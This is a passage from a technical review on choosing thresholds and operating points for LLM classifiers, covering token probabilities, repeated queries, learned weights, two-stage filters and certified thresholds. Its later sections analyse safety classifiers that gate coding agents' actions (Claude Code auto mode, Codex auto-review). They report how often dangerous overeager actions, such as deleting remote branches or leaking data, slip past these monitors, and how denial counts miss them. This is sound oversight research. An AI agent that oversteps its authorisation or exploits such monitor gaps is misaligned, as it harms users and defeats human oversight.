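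Wang, Zhang and Choi found a similar effect in judges, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to safety data. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before grading a text, the standard deviation of its grade probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with grades rescaled from 0 to 1. With expected grades, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. A plausible explanation is that once the model has written out one line of argument, the label probabilities measure how well the label follows from that argument rather than how likely the argument was to be right.

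The objection loses force as the limit loosens. For QwQ-32B on hallucination detection, reasoning caught up at a false positive rate of about 3%:

| Limit on the false positive rate | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| 3% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| 5% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| 15% | 77.4% | 84.8% |

With reasoning, the same model was still far behind on the safety datasets at a limit of 5% (40.2% against 59.1%). Hallucination detection requires comparing an answer with its documents, so reasoning is probably more useful there.

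### Averaging the two scores

Chegini and colleagues propose running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two token scores. Suppose a harmless text scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.40 without, while an unsafe one scores 0.99 and 0.90. The reasoning scores tie, but the averages are 0.695 and 0.945. When reasoning has pushed many cases to nearly the same extreme, the score without reasoning determines their order, which replaces the random tie-breaking described in the previous section. An operator who already pays for the reasoning pays little more for the second run, because it produces only a label.

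The average is also useful when reasoning helps at strict limits, as it did on CovidQA, a dataset of questions about the coronavirus. QwQ-32B's recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged. Reasoning also raised the recall of the other two reasoning models by more than 35 points here. Chegini and colleagues attribute this exception to the low false positive rate with reasoning, which was 2.4% even at a threshold of 0.5 and so left few confident errors to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because on questions about company finances the rate was 12.4% and reasoning still raised recall slightly, from 10.2% to 15.8%.

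The results on safety are less favourable. In five standard models, averaging gave the following recall at a 1% false positive rate:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

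For two of the five models, leaving out the reasoning entirely would have been better, and for the other three the average gained 1.3 points at most. Its advantage is that it protects against choosing the wrong mode, since the operator may not know in advance whether a task resembles CovidQA. With a few hundred labelled cases, it would be worth testing all three options at the intended limit. (Chegini and colleagues also tried telling the model how certain it must be before flagging a text, which a later section covers.)

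### Which interfaces still return token probabilities

The newest commercial models often do not provide token probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support logprobs. The documentation of AI SDK, a third-party toolkit for calling models, states that GPT-6 and all later OpenAI models also lack support.

Access had already narrowed before then, according to developers on OpenAI's forum. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the restriction on reasoning models back to o1-preview, and one in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that the GPT-5 series returns. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting logprobs from both models with reasoning switched off, but receiving an empty list whenever the request also enforced a fixed output format. This makes the workaround less useful for classifiers,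 which often rely on such formats. A user showed in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that an older model, GPT-4.1 nano, accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

Since June, developers have been able to request OpenAI's moderation scores along with a model's response, which helps if OpenAI's categories match the operator's own rules. In October, OpenAI released a Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers. This is close to what a classifier does, but there is no mention of probabilities in the changelog entries.

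Merdjanovska and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon, list Claude and Amazon's Bedrock service among the interfaces that return no logprobs. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini rejected requests for logprobs sent through its OpenAI-compatible interface. It is unclear from this report whether Gemini's own interface returns them.

Operators who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every token probability, though the classifier is then no longer a black box. They may lose some accuracy compared with the newest commercial models. At strict limits on false positives, the loss could be smaller than general benchmarks suggest, because much of the newer models' strength comes from reasoning, which lowered recall at those limits. None of these experiments compares an open model's token score with a current commercial model's written confidence,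 which is the comparison such an operator would need.

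## The case for asking the model several times

If the interface returns only text, the operator cannot see any underlying score behind a written 0.95, so supporters of repeated querying conclude that finer resolution has to come from new answers. Asking for a more precise number in the same answer would take fewer queries, but the extra digits carry little information. When Sun and colleagues requested confidences with three decimals, ranking quality fell in all six combinations of model and dataset they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA, PR-AUC dropped from 0.936 to 0.580, slightly less than random scores would give.

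### Counting votes

The simplest way to use more answers is to ask the same yes-or-no question $k$ times, at a temperature above zero, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. The possible scores are $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$, so $k$ calls give at most $k+1$ levels. Twenty calls give at most 21, about as many as models use when they write a score in a single call. Under the accept-or-defer rule, 14 votes for "yes" and 14 for "no" count as the same confidence, so the 21 scores give only 11 levels of confidence.

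The share is also a rough estimate. If the model answers "yes" to a case with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}},\qquad\text{which for } p=0.5 \text{ and } k=20 \text{ is } \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{20}}\approx 0.112.$$

Two cases about which the model is equally uncertain can therefore easily end up 11 percentage points apart. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,500 calls per case.

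The error is smaller near 0 and 1, but cases there often get the same vote count. A case with $p=0.99$ gets twenty "yes" votes 82% of the time, and one with $p=0.999$ gets them 98% of the time, so twenty votes rarely separate the two. If votes followed the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, which cluster near 0 and 1, at least 53% to 77% of cases would get unanimous votes and share one confidence level.

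An operator can use two calls per case to estimate how many cases could get a mixed vote after more calls. A mixed vote requires at least one later answer to differ from the first, so if two calls disagree on a share $d$ of cases, at most a share $(k-1)d$ can have a mixed vote after $k$ calls. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, asked small open models whether a sentence answers a question. At a temperature of 0.2, two calls to Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers on about 0.6% of cases, so twenty calls would leave at least 88% of cases unanimous. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern with Gemma 3 4B, which answered 2,000 questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 48% of them and wrong all ten times on 36%.

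Votes also did poorly in the comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues. The area under the ROC curve for separating right from wrong answers was 0.573 with four votes and 0.661 with one written confidence score, although the votes cost more than twice as much.

### Averaging written probabilities

Repeated calls are more useful if each returns a probability. Beyazit and colleagues tested both kinds of repetition with Claude 3.0 Sonnet on their combined data, at a temperature of 1:

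| Score | Calls | Distinct values | Granularity of precision | Granularity of recall | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written probability | 1 | 15 | 0.078 | 0.451 | 0.73 |
| Share of 20 labels | 20 | 97 | 0.168 | 0.552 | 0.73 |
| Average of 20 written probabilities | 20 | 2,291 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.78 |

Twenty votes gave no better control over recall than one call, and worse control over precision. The scores took 97 distinct values, which is puzzling because twenty votes allow only 21, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps some answers were unreadable and were left out of the count. The denominator could then be any number up to 20, which allows 129 values. Most of these would be rare, which would also explain why the extra values didn't help.

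Averaging the written probabilities works better than counting votes because a vote records only whether an answer is above or below 0.5. Suppose the model writes 0.95 fourteen times and 0.90 six times for one post, and 0.95 five times and 0.85 fifteen times for another. Both posts get twenty "yes" votes, but their averages are 0.935 and 0.875. The average of twenty two-decimal numbers can take 2,001 values, even if the model writes a few of those numbers far more often than the rest. The average also has a smaller sampling error. If the written probabilities for a post have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of twenty has a standard error of about 0.011, a tenth of the vote's error at $p=0.5$.

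By asking several times, the operator in effect reconstructs the model's distribution over written numbers, which the digit probabilities in the previous section give in a single call. On film reviews alone, averaging the answers raised the number of distinct values from 11 to 238 and improved the granularity of recall from 0.71 to 0.06.

Beyazit and colleagues also tried to vary the answers with fewer calls. On the film reviews, they asked once with the hint that the answer was "positive" and once with the hint that it was "negative", then averaged the two probabilities. These two calls gave 27 distinct values and a recall granularity of 0.33, with nearly the same PR-AUC as twenty calls (0.986 against 0.988). On the combined data, requesting a list of 20 independent estimates in one answer and picking one at random improved recall granularity to 0.075. But the random pick acts partly like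 the added noise discussed in an earlier section, and on the individual datasets it lowered the average area under the ROC curve from 0.80 to 0.76.

### When the answers agree on a mistake

Asking the model several times averages out errors that vary from call to call. It can't correct a mistake the model makes every time, and the agreement between calls can then be mistaken for confidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. On difficult multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. For 28% of the questions, every student who used GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement.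 These questions are much harder than most moderation decisions, so the error rates won't carry over, but the same problem could occur in moderation if the model consistently misreads a rule, because its votes would then be unanimous and wrong.

Agreement between repeated answers can still be a better guide to correctness than asking the model to check itself. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared each answer with 15 further answers to the same question. On arithmetic problems, their best agreement measure separated right from wrong answers with an ROC area of 0.88, while the best language-model judge reached 0.51. However, the judge could give only three answers ("correct", "incorrect" or "not sure"), and the models (GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro) are old.

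Repeating the question can also improve the decision itself. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three runs matched human judgments better than a single run did on average. Liu shows how to tell in advance whether this will happen. The operator asks twice about each case in a labelled sample. If the calls are independent, a majority of three is certain to be more accurate than one call when

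$$P(\text{exactly one answer right})>2\,P(\text{both answers wrong}).$$

For two settings that Liu had chosen in advance, this analysis gave a lower bound of about 0.7 percentage points on the gain from a third call. The third call then brought gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points, the larger with Phi-4-mini at a high temperature and the question reworded on every call.

### Ten different questions

Sun and colleagues took rewording further by asking ten different questions about each case. They set the temperature to 0, so all the variety came from the questions, and they tested two ways of varying them.

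The first method uses ten paraphrases of the classification prompt. The model answers each with a label and a confidence, which are converted into the probability of the positive class. The second method replaces the prompt with ten named yes-or-no sub-questions, written by hand for each dataset. For MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the sub-questions include *lexical_overlap* (shared words) and *semantic_entail* (whether the meaning follows). Each sub-question takes a separate call, which returns a score from 0 to 1 and a short written reason.

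Either way, a case becomes a list of ten numbers $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, combines them:

$$s=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{10}x_{10}+b),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_j$ and constant $b$ come from labelled cases. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, used three quarters of the rest to fit the weights and the last quarter for temperature scaling. With 1,000 cases, that makes 525 for fitting, 175 for scaling and 300 for testing.

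Training on a quarter of the labels gave almost the same performance, and Sun and colleagues put the minimum for the sub-question version at about 155 labelled cases. But 62% to 66% of their cases are positive, so those 155 would include about a hundred positives. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rules, 155 random posts would contain one or two violations. Finding a hundred would take about 10,000 labelled posts, or a sample deliberately enriched with violations.

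Resolution improved greatly because ten answers with six possible values each can form about 60 million combinations, and the regression gives most of them different scores. The table shows medians for the accept-or-defer rule across the 25 pairs of model and dataset.

| | One written score | Ten sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance levels | 6 | 228 |
| Share of cases in the largest tied group | 58% | 3% |
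| Entropy of the levels (maximum about 3.0) | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The test sets have about 300 cases, so 228 levels is close to one per case. The number of levels rose in 22 of the 25 combinations. The other three all involve GPT-5-nano, whose scores stayed at a single level. Asking more questions adds resolution only if the model's answers differ between cases.

### A finer score that often ranks worse

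The regression on sub-questions had a higher PR-AUC than one written score in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and the regression on paraphrases in 9. These are the largest changes in each direction, with some milder ones:

| Model and dataset | One written score | Sub-questions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MNLI | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
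| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, BoolQ | 0.976 | 0.772 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, PubMedQA | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.960 |

Random scores would give about 0.62 on PubMedQA, so GPT-4.1-mini lost nearly all of its ability to rank cases there with sub-questions. It kept that ability with paraphrases, which suggests that the sub-questions caused the loss.

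Sun and colleagues conclude that extra queries help weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 0.153 on MNLI, and can harm strong ones. The dataset may matter as much as the model. Excluding GPT-5-nano, paraphrases improved the ranking in three of the nine model-dataset combinations with accuracy below 85%, all three on MNLI. In the eight combinations with accuracy above 90%, sub-questions lowered PR-AUC by 0.078 on average, while paraphrases left it about the same.

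The count of wins is probably too harsh on the finer scores. GPT-5-nano gave every BoolQ case the same score, so its PR-AUC should equal the share of positives, about 0.62. The published value is 0.812, halfway between 0.62 and 1, which is what a straight line on the precision-recall plot would give. Straight lines flatter coarse scores, as an earlier section showed, and do little for a score with 228 levels. In 10 of the 16 combinations that paraphrases did not win, they tied or fell short by less than 0.01, so a stepped calculation might well turn some of these around. It would not rescue the sub-questions of GPT-4.1-mini. (Whether the finer scores let a system automate more cases at the same risk, and whether plain noise would do as well, are matters for a later section.)

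### Why the answers need learned weights

Plain averaging requires no labels, but it fails if the answers point in different directions. The table gives PR-AUC averaged over the models:

| Dataset | One written score | Sub-questions, averaged | Sub-questions, weighted | Paraphrases, averaged | Paraphrases, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.930 | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.895 | 0.928 |
| MNLI | 0.917 | 0.462 | 0.912 | 0.587 | 0.945 |
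| PubMedQA | 0.910 | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.890 |

In the MNLI experiment, the positive class is "does not follow", so a high score for *semantic_entail* is evidence for the negative class. Reading it as a vote for the positive class would be right only 26% of the time. Averaging combines such answers with others that point the opposite way. The result was 0.462, well below the 0.66 that random scores would give, so the average ranked many cases backwards.

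The regression gives *semantic_entail* a negative weight, which turns an answer that is usually wrong into useful evidence. In a separate check, correcting the directions by hand before averaging raised PR-AUC from 0.51 to only 0.82, so the sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs. The paraphrases also averaged below chance on MNLI, though they all ask for the same decision. The paper doesn't say why, but some wordings may have swapped the meaning of "yes" and "no", and an operator without labels might never notice.

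Other results support learned weights less clearly. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combined the score probabilities of six models that grade texts. Weights learned for each example gave an average correlation with human grades of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. The best single grader in each setting averaged 0.341, and with ten settings the gain over it was inconclusive. Bouchard and Chauhan tried combining their confidence measures with logistic regression, but most of the individual measures beat it, so they used a tuned weighted average instead.

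### What a named sub-question gives a reviewer

Paraphrases usually rank cases at least as well as sub-questions, so the argument for sub-questions is that a person can read them. Each has a name, a weight and a logged reason, which let a reviewer who receives a deferred case see which answer most affected the score and check it first.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two MNLI cases that GPT-4o-mini scored under the same weights. These are five of the ten sub-questions:

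| Sub-question | Case A | Case B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *quantifier_mismatch* | 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.63 |
| *subsequence* | 0.80 | 0.90 | −1.21 |
| *negation_flip* | 1.00 | 0.90 | −2.29 |
| *lexical_overlap* | 0.75 | 0.50 | −2.60 |
| *semantic_entail* | 0.90 | 0.90 | −2.71 |
| Combined score | 0.088 | 0.13 | |
| Correct class | Follows | Does not follow | |

The single written score was 0.85 for both cases, which means "does not follow". That was wrong for A and right for B. The sub-questions lowered both scores sharply, which corrected A but made B confidently wrong. A reviewer would see that B's score depends largely on the claim that the meaning follows, and could reject that claim after reading the two sentences. But B has a confidence of 0.87, so a reviewer sees it only if the threshold is higher than that. Otherwise, the reasons can only help someone who audits the decision later.

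The explanations are less reliable than the names suggest. The weight on *negation_flip* pushes strongly towards "follows", even though the name suggests evidence that one sentence contradicts the other. When the researchers refitted the regression on ten resampled splits, only five to seven of the ten weights kept the same sign. They also don't claim that the written reasons reflect how the model reached its answers. I would use a sub-question to find something worth checking, not to explain the decision.

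### Reducing the tenfold cost

At ten calls per case, 100,000 posts a day require a million calls. If the operator only needs a majority answer, stopping early reduces that number. In Ding's data, stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer calls with the same error rate. Stopping early doesn't make the scores any finer, however, because the cases that stop early are the ones with tied scores.

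A model can answer several sub-questions in one call. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer ten yes-or-no questions about a case in a single call, then fed the answers to a logistic regression. The model also wrote the questions and revised them over 15 rounds, guided by the regression's errors, which took about 5,000 extra calls before deployment. This method was more accurate than direct classification on credit risk (69.0% against 50.7%) and emotions (41.0% against 38.7%), but less accurate on news topics (81.3% against 89.7%). Each test used only about 100 cases, and the paper doesn't measure resolution. Ten yes-or-no answers allow at most 1,024 different scores, which would still be far more than a model gives when it writes a score directly.

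An operator could also ask the extra questions only about the tied group where the target falls, though none of these studies tests this. In the six-score example, a precision target of 90% falls within the 300 cases at 0.95. Asking ten more questions about each of them adds 3,000 calls to the original 10,000, or 1.3 calls per case in total. Suppose the new answers ranked the group well enough that its best 200 cases contained 180 of the 240 positives. The system could then flag those 200 and the 100 cases that scored higher, with 93% precision and 56% recall, compared with 32% recall when it breaks the ties at random.

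## The case for setting the operating point by instructions and stages

Some operators have the model return only a decision, such as "flag" or "don't flag", instead of a score. They move the operating point by telling the model how cautious to be, or by sending flagged cases through a second, more careful stage. This works through any interface and doesn't rely on a confidence score, which the model would round. It also needs little more than one call per case, so it is less expensive than asking ten questions about every case to get a finer score.

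### Telling the model how certain to be

Chegini and colleagues added a sentence to their safety prompt telling the model to output "unsafe" only if it was at least X% certain, with X between 60 and 99. If a model had a calibrated estimate and followed the instruction exactly, X would be an ordinary threshold that the operator could set to any value.

The instruction helped most when the models reasoned before answering. On ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts, asking for 90% certainty raised recall at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another reasoning model. Without reasoning, the gains were smaller or absent, but recall was still better overall than with reasoning. QwQ-32B reached 46.8% on ToxicChat without reasoning or a certainty instruction, though with a somewhat different prompt.

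The gain in recall at a 1% false positive rate means that the instruction improved the ranking, perhaps because the models considered harmless readings more seriously as they reasoned. The researchers still scored each text by its token probability and chose the cut-off that gave the 1% rate. If the instruction had only made the models more cautious, it would have moved the decision along the same curve, and recall at that rate would have stayed the same. The results therefore don't show that the instruction works as a threshold. An operator who sees only text would have to run each wording on labelled cases to find where the plain verdict falls on the curve for each X.

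Raising a score threshold can only shrink the set of flagged posts, but a stricter instruction may also add posts to it. A model told to flag a post only if it is at least 90% certain may flag one that it cleared when the instruction said 80%, because it judges the post again under each instruction.

### A cautious filter and a careful second look

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main deployed example of staging. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked permission before running most of them. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many probably stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides instead. A positive is an action that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The classifier blocks any action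 it flags as positive.

File reads and edits inside the project mostly skip the classifier. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a first stage that answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the first stage flags an action, a second stage makes the final decision. It gets the same input, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation, but its final instruction asks for careful reasoning. Neither stage receives the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence the decision.

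Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The set of overeager actions is small because the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice. A miss rate of 17% is about 9 of 52. With $\hat p=9/52$, $n=52$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

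$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\approx\;0.09\text{ to }0.30.$$

The system might therefore miss anywhere from one dangerous action in eleven to nearly one in three. The false positive rate is much more certain, at 0.3% to 0.5%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so it may be an average over several runs. It is probably also too low, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same set.

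### The arithmetic of two stages

The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false positive rate of the first stage. Let $r_{2|1}$ be the share of its true positives that the second stage also flags, and $f_{2|1}$ the same share for its false positives. Then the whole system has

$$r=r_1\,r_{2|1},\qquad f=f_1\,f_{2|1}.$$

Adding a second stage can only lower recall and the false positive rate, or leave them unchanged, because it can keep at most all of the first stage's flags. In auto mode, $r_{2|1}=0.83/0.934\approx 0.89$ and $f_{2|1}=0.004/0.085\approx 0.047$. The second stage removes 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also drops 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

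This is a good trade when positives are rare. Suppose a moderation classifier had the same error rates on the earlier platform's 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules:

| | Posts flagged | Violations found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9,349 | 934 | 10% |
| Both stages | 1,226 | 830 | 68% |

The reasoning stage would run on 9,349 posts, so the system would make about 1.09 calls per post, compared with ten for the sub-questions in the previous section.

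But the table also contains every operating point the system has. Two yes-or-no stages amount to a score with three values: cleared at once, flagged and then cleared, and flagged twice. An operator who needs 90% recall can't get it by requiring both stages to flag a post, and using the first stage alone produces 21 times as many false positives. Without rewording the instructions, the only way to get a result in between is to review a random share of the posts on which the stages disagree. Reviewing 67% of those 8,123 posts would bring recall to 90%, with about 6,700 reviews in total. Only 1.3% of those posts are violations, hardly more than among all posts, so the extra reviews would find few violations.

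The equations above hold whether or not the stages make the same mistakes, but predicting the combined result from separate tests of each stage requires an assumption about how much their errors overlap. *Agentic Security* (2026), which concerns automated searches for software vulnerabilities, gives an example with 5% prevalence. The first stage has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and the second has 85% and 10%. If their errors are independent, multiplying the rates gives a combined recall of 76.5% and a false positive rate of 3%, and precision rises from 14% after the first stage to 57% after the second. The paper warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so the pair acts like a single detector with added latency.

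A second stage can help even when its errors overlap with the first stage's. If the first stage flagged everything the second would flag, the pair would have the second stage's own 85% recall and 10% false positive rate, and a precision of 31%. That is well below the 57% expected with independent errors but still more than twice the first stage's precision, and recall would be higher than with independent errors. Auto mode uses one model for both stages, and its second stage still removes nearly all false alarms, apparently because the stages differ enough in caution and reasoning.

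A more serious constraint is that the second stage never receives the positives that the first one clears. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this loss on 2,364 web pages, using a small image model to choose which pages to forward to a larger model that checked for overlays covering part of the page. To keep 95% of the overlays, the small model had to forward 88.6% of the pages. When it forwarded 46.7%, it lost 31% of the overlays. The paper recommends running the larger model on every page. A first stage that takes little compute only saves work if it already ranks cases well, as auto mode's does.

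### Other staged systems in use

Several companies describe using a filter that misses little, followed by a model that needs more compute. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small classifiers with high recall first determine whether content concerns a domain such as biology or self-harm, and a reasoning model then checks it against a detailed policy. Safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches, which explains the interest in filtering first. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video moderation system whose filter compares new uploads with a bank of high-risk examples and passes similar ones to a large multimodal model. Moderators can change what the filter catches by changing the examples, without retraining.

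The filter can also be part of the model it protects. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe on the model's internal activations screens every exchange and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, for about 1% extra compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The operator of a black-box classifier can't build such a probe because it requires access to the model's activations.

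The first stage for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a sandbox, a fixed boundary that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. A separate reviewing agent judges each request to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. In tests, it approved 99.1% of real requests and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones.

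This design gives the operator another way to control the workload. If the reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to widen the sandbox for specific folders and commands before making the reviewer more lenient. Such a rule has a predictable effect, unlike a new instruction, but the reviewer no longer sees any of the actions the rule covers.

### Deferring by count

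A classifier that outputs only yes or no provides no range of uncertain scores to send to a person. Auto mode instead counts blocked actions to decide when to involve the user. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and looks for a safer way to continue. The user takes over after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the exact rules. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total count lasts through the session and resets only when it reaches its own limit. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action at the prompt. Users can't change either limit. If the agent is running with no one to ask, it skips the blocked action and continues, whereas in the original design the session ended.

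Isolated false positives rarely trigger this rule. If false positives were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 classified actions to accumulate 20 of them, and the chance that three given actions in a row were all false positives would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, errors cluster, because an agent whose task requires a certain server will keep trying to reach it. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Counting blocks therefore picks out sessions with a recurring conflict between the agent and the classifier, which a person can often resolve with one answer.

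Codex has a similar rule, which interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The second limit depends on the recent rate of denials, so a turn doesn't reach it merely by being long. A long enough session eventually reaches Anthropic's limit, because that limit counts total denials.

Both rules are weak because they count only blocks. A dangerous action that the classifier allows adds nothing to the count, so the 17% that it misses never reach the user this way. A score could have sent some of them to a person as doubtful cases. The limits are also hard to tune, even for the companies that set them. Lowering the limit from 3 to 2 would send more sessions to users, but how many more depends on what the agent does after a block, which the classifier's error rates don't measure.

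### What each new wording costs

An operator with a numerical score can run the model once on a labelled sample and read off the precision and recall at every threshold. An operator who uses instructions has to run the model again for each new wording. The same labels can be reused, but an operator who tries many wordings on one sample and keeps the best will tend to overestimate how well it performs. The sample also has to be large, because measuring a recall near 85% to within five percentage points takes about 200 positives, or 20,000 randomly chosen posts when 1% break the rules.

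The result of a change is also hard to predict. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Rewording the prompt to fix this did more harm than good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a more successful revision, which mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. On test cases that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of what the old one had caught, which lowering a threshold could not have caused. The post gives no new false positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall.

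Error rates measured on one workload may not hold on another. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests written to leave the scope or risk of the task unclear. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload. Because both error rates were far higher than Anthropic's, adjusting the classifier's caution alone would not have restored the published performance.

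There is less evidence on whether a wording that works for one model also works for another. The 90% certainty instruction brought similar gains on ToxicChat for QwQ-32B and K2-Think, but the gains shrank when the same models ran without reasoning. Auto mode's classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the rates for Sonnet 4.6 describe an earlier system. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and found that it blocked the harmless command in 3.9% of the paper's safe tasks, about ten times Anthropic's rate. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell whether the change of model caused the increase.

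Their experiments do show a limit of instructions and stages. No wording can separate two cases whose text is identical, and a second stage helps only if it receives information that the first did not. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command, differing only in the code that the command ran. Giving their own approver the full conversation instead of the command alone reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, but it raised false blocks on the safe twins from 52.0% to 61.8%, so the approver had mostly become stricter. When it also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%.

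## The case for certifying a target or declaring it unreachable

With any of these methods, the operator chooses the settings on a labelled sample, so the precision and recall measured there are only estimates of performance on future cases. Supporters of certification argue that estimates are not enough, and that the operator should get either a threshold that meets the target on future cases with a stated probability, such as 95%, or a clear answer that no threshold does.

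The usual practice is to take the threshold with the highest recall or coverage among those that meet the target on the sample, which favours thresholds that did well on the sample by luck. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, ran this procedure 100 times with a precision target of 90%, and precision was below 65% in more than half of the runs. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that, with GPT-6 Luna, thresholds chosen for a risk of 5% exceeded it on new cases in 49% to 62% of the combinations of language and random split. This is roughly the expected rate, since an unbiased estimate is too optimistic about half the time. Published coverage figures can have the same weakness. Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test cases themselves, so their paper calls its coverage figures an upper bound.

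### Testing each threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator first fixes a list of candidate thresholds, then labels a random sample. For each candidate, the method assumes that the threshold misses the target and computes how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would then be. If the target allows an error rate of $\alpha$ and the sample has $k$ errors among $n$ flagged cases, this probability is at most

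$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

A small $p$ is evidence that the threshold meets the target. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will have a small $p$ by chance, so the method has to correct for the number tested. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by the number of candidates. The operator can then choose any threshold that passes, because the probability that at least one of them misses the target is at most $\delta$.

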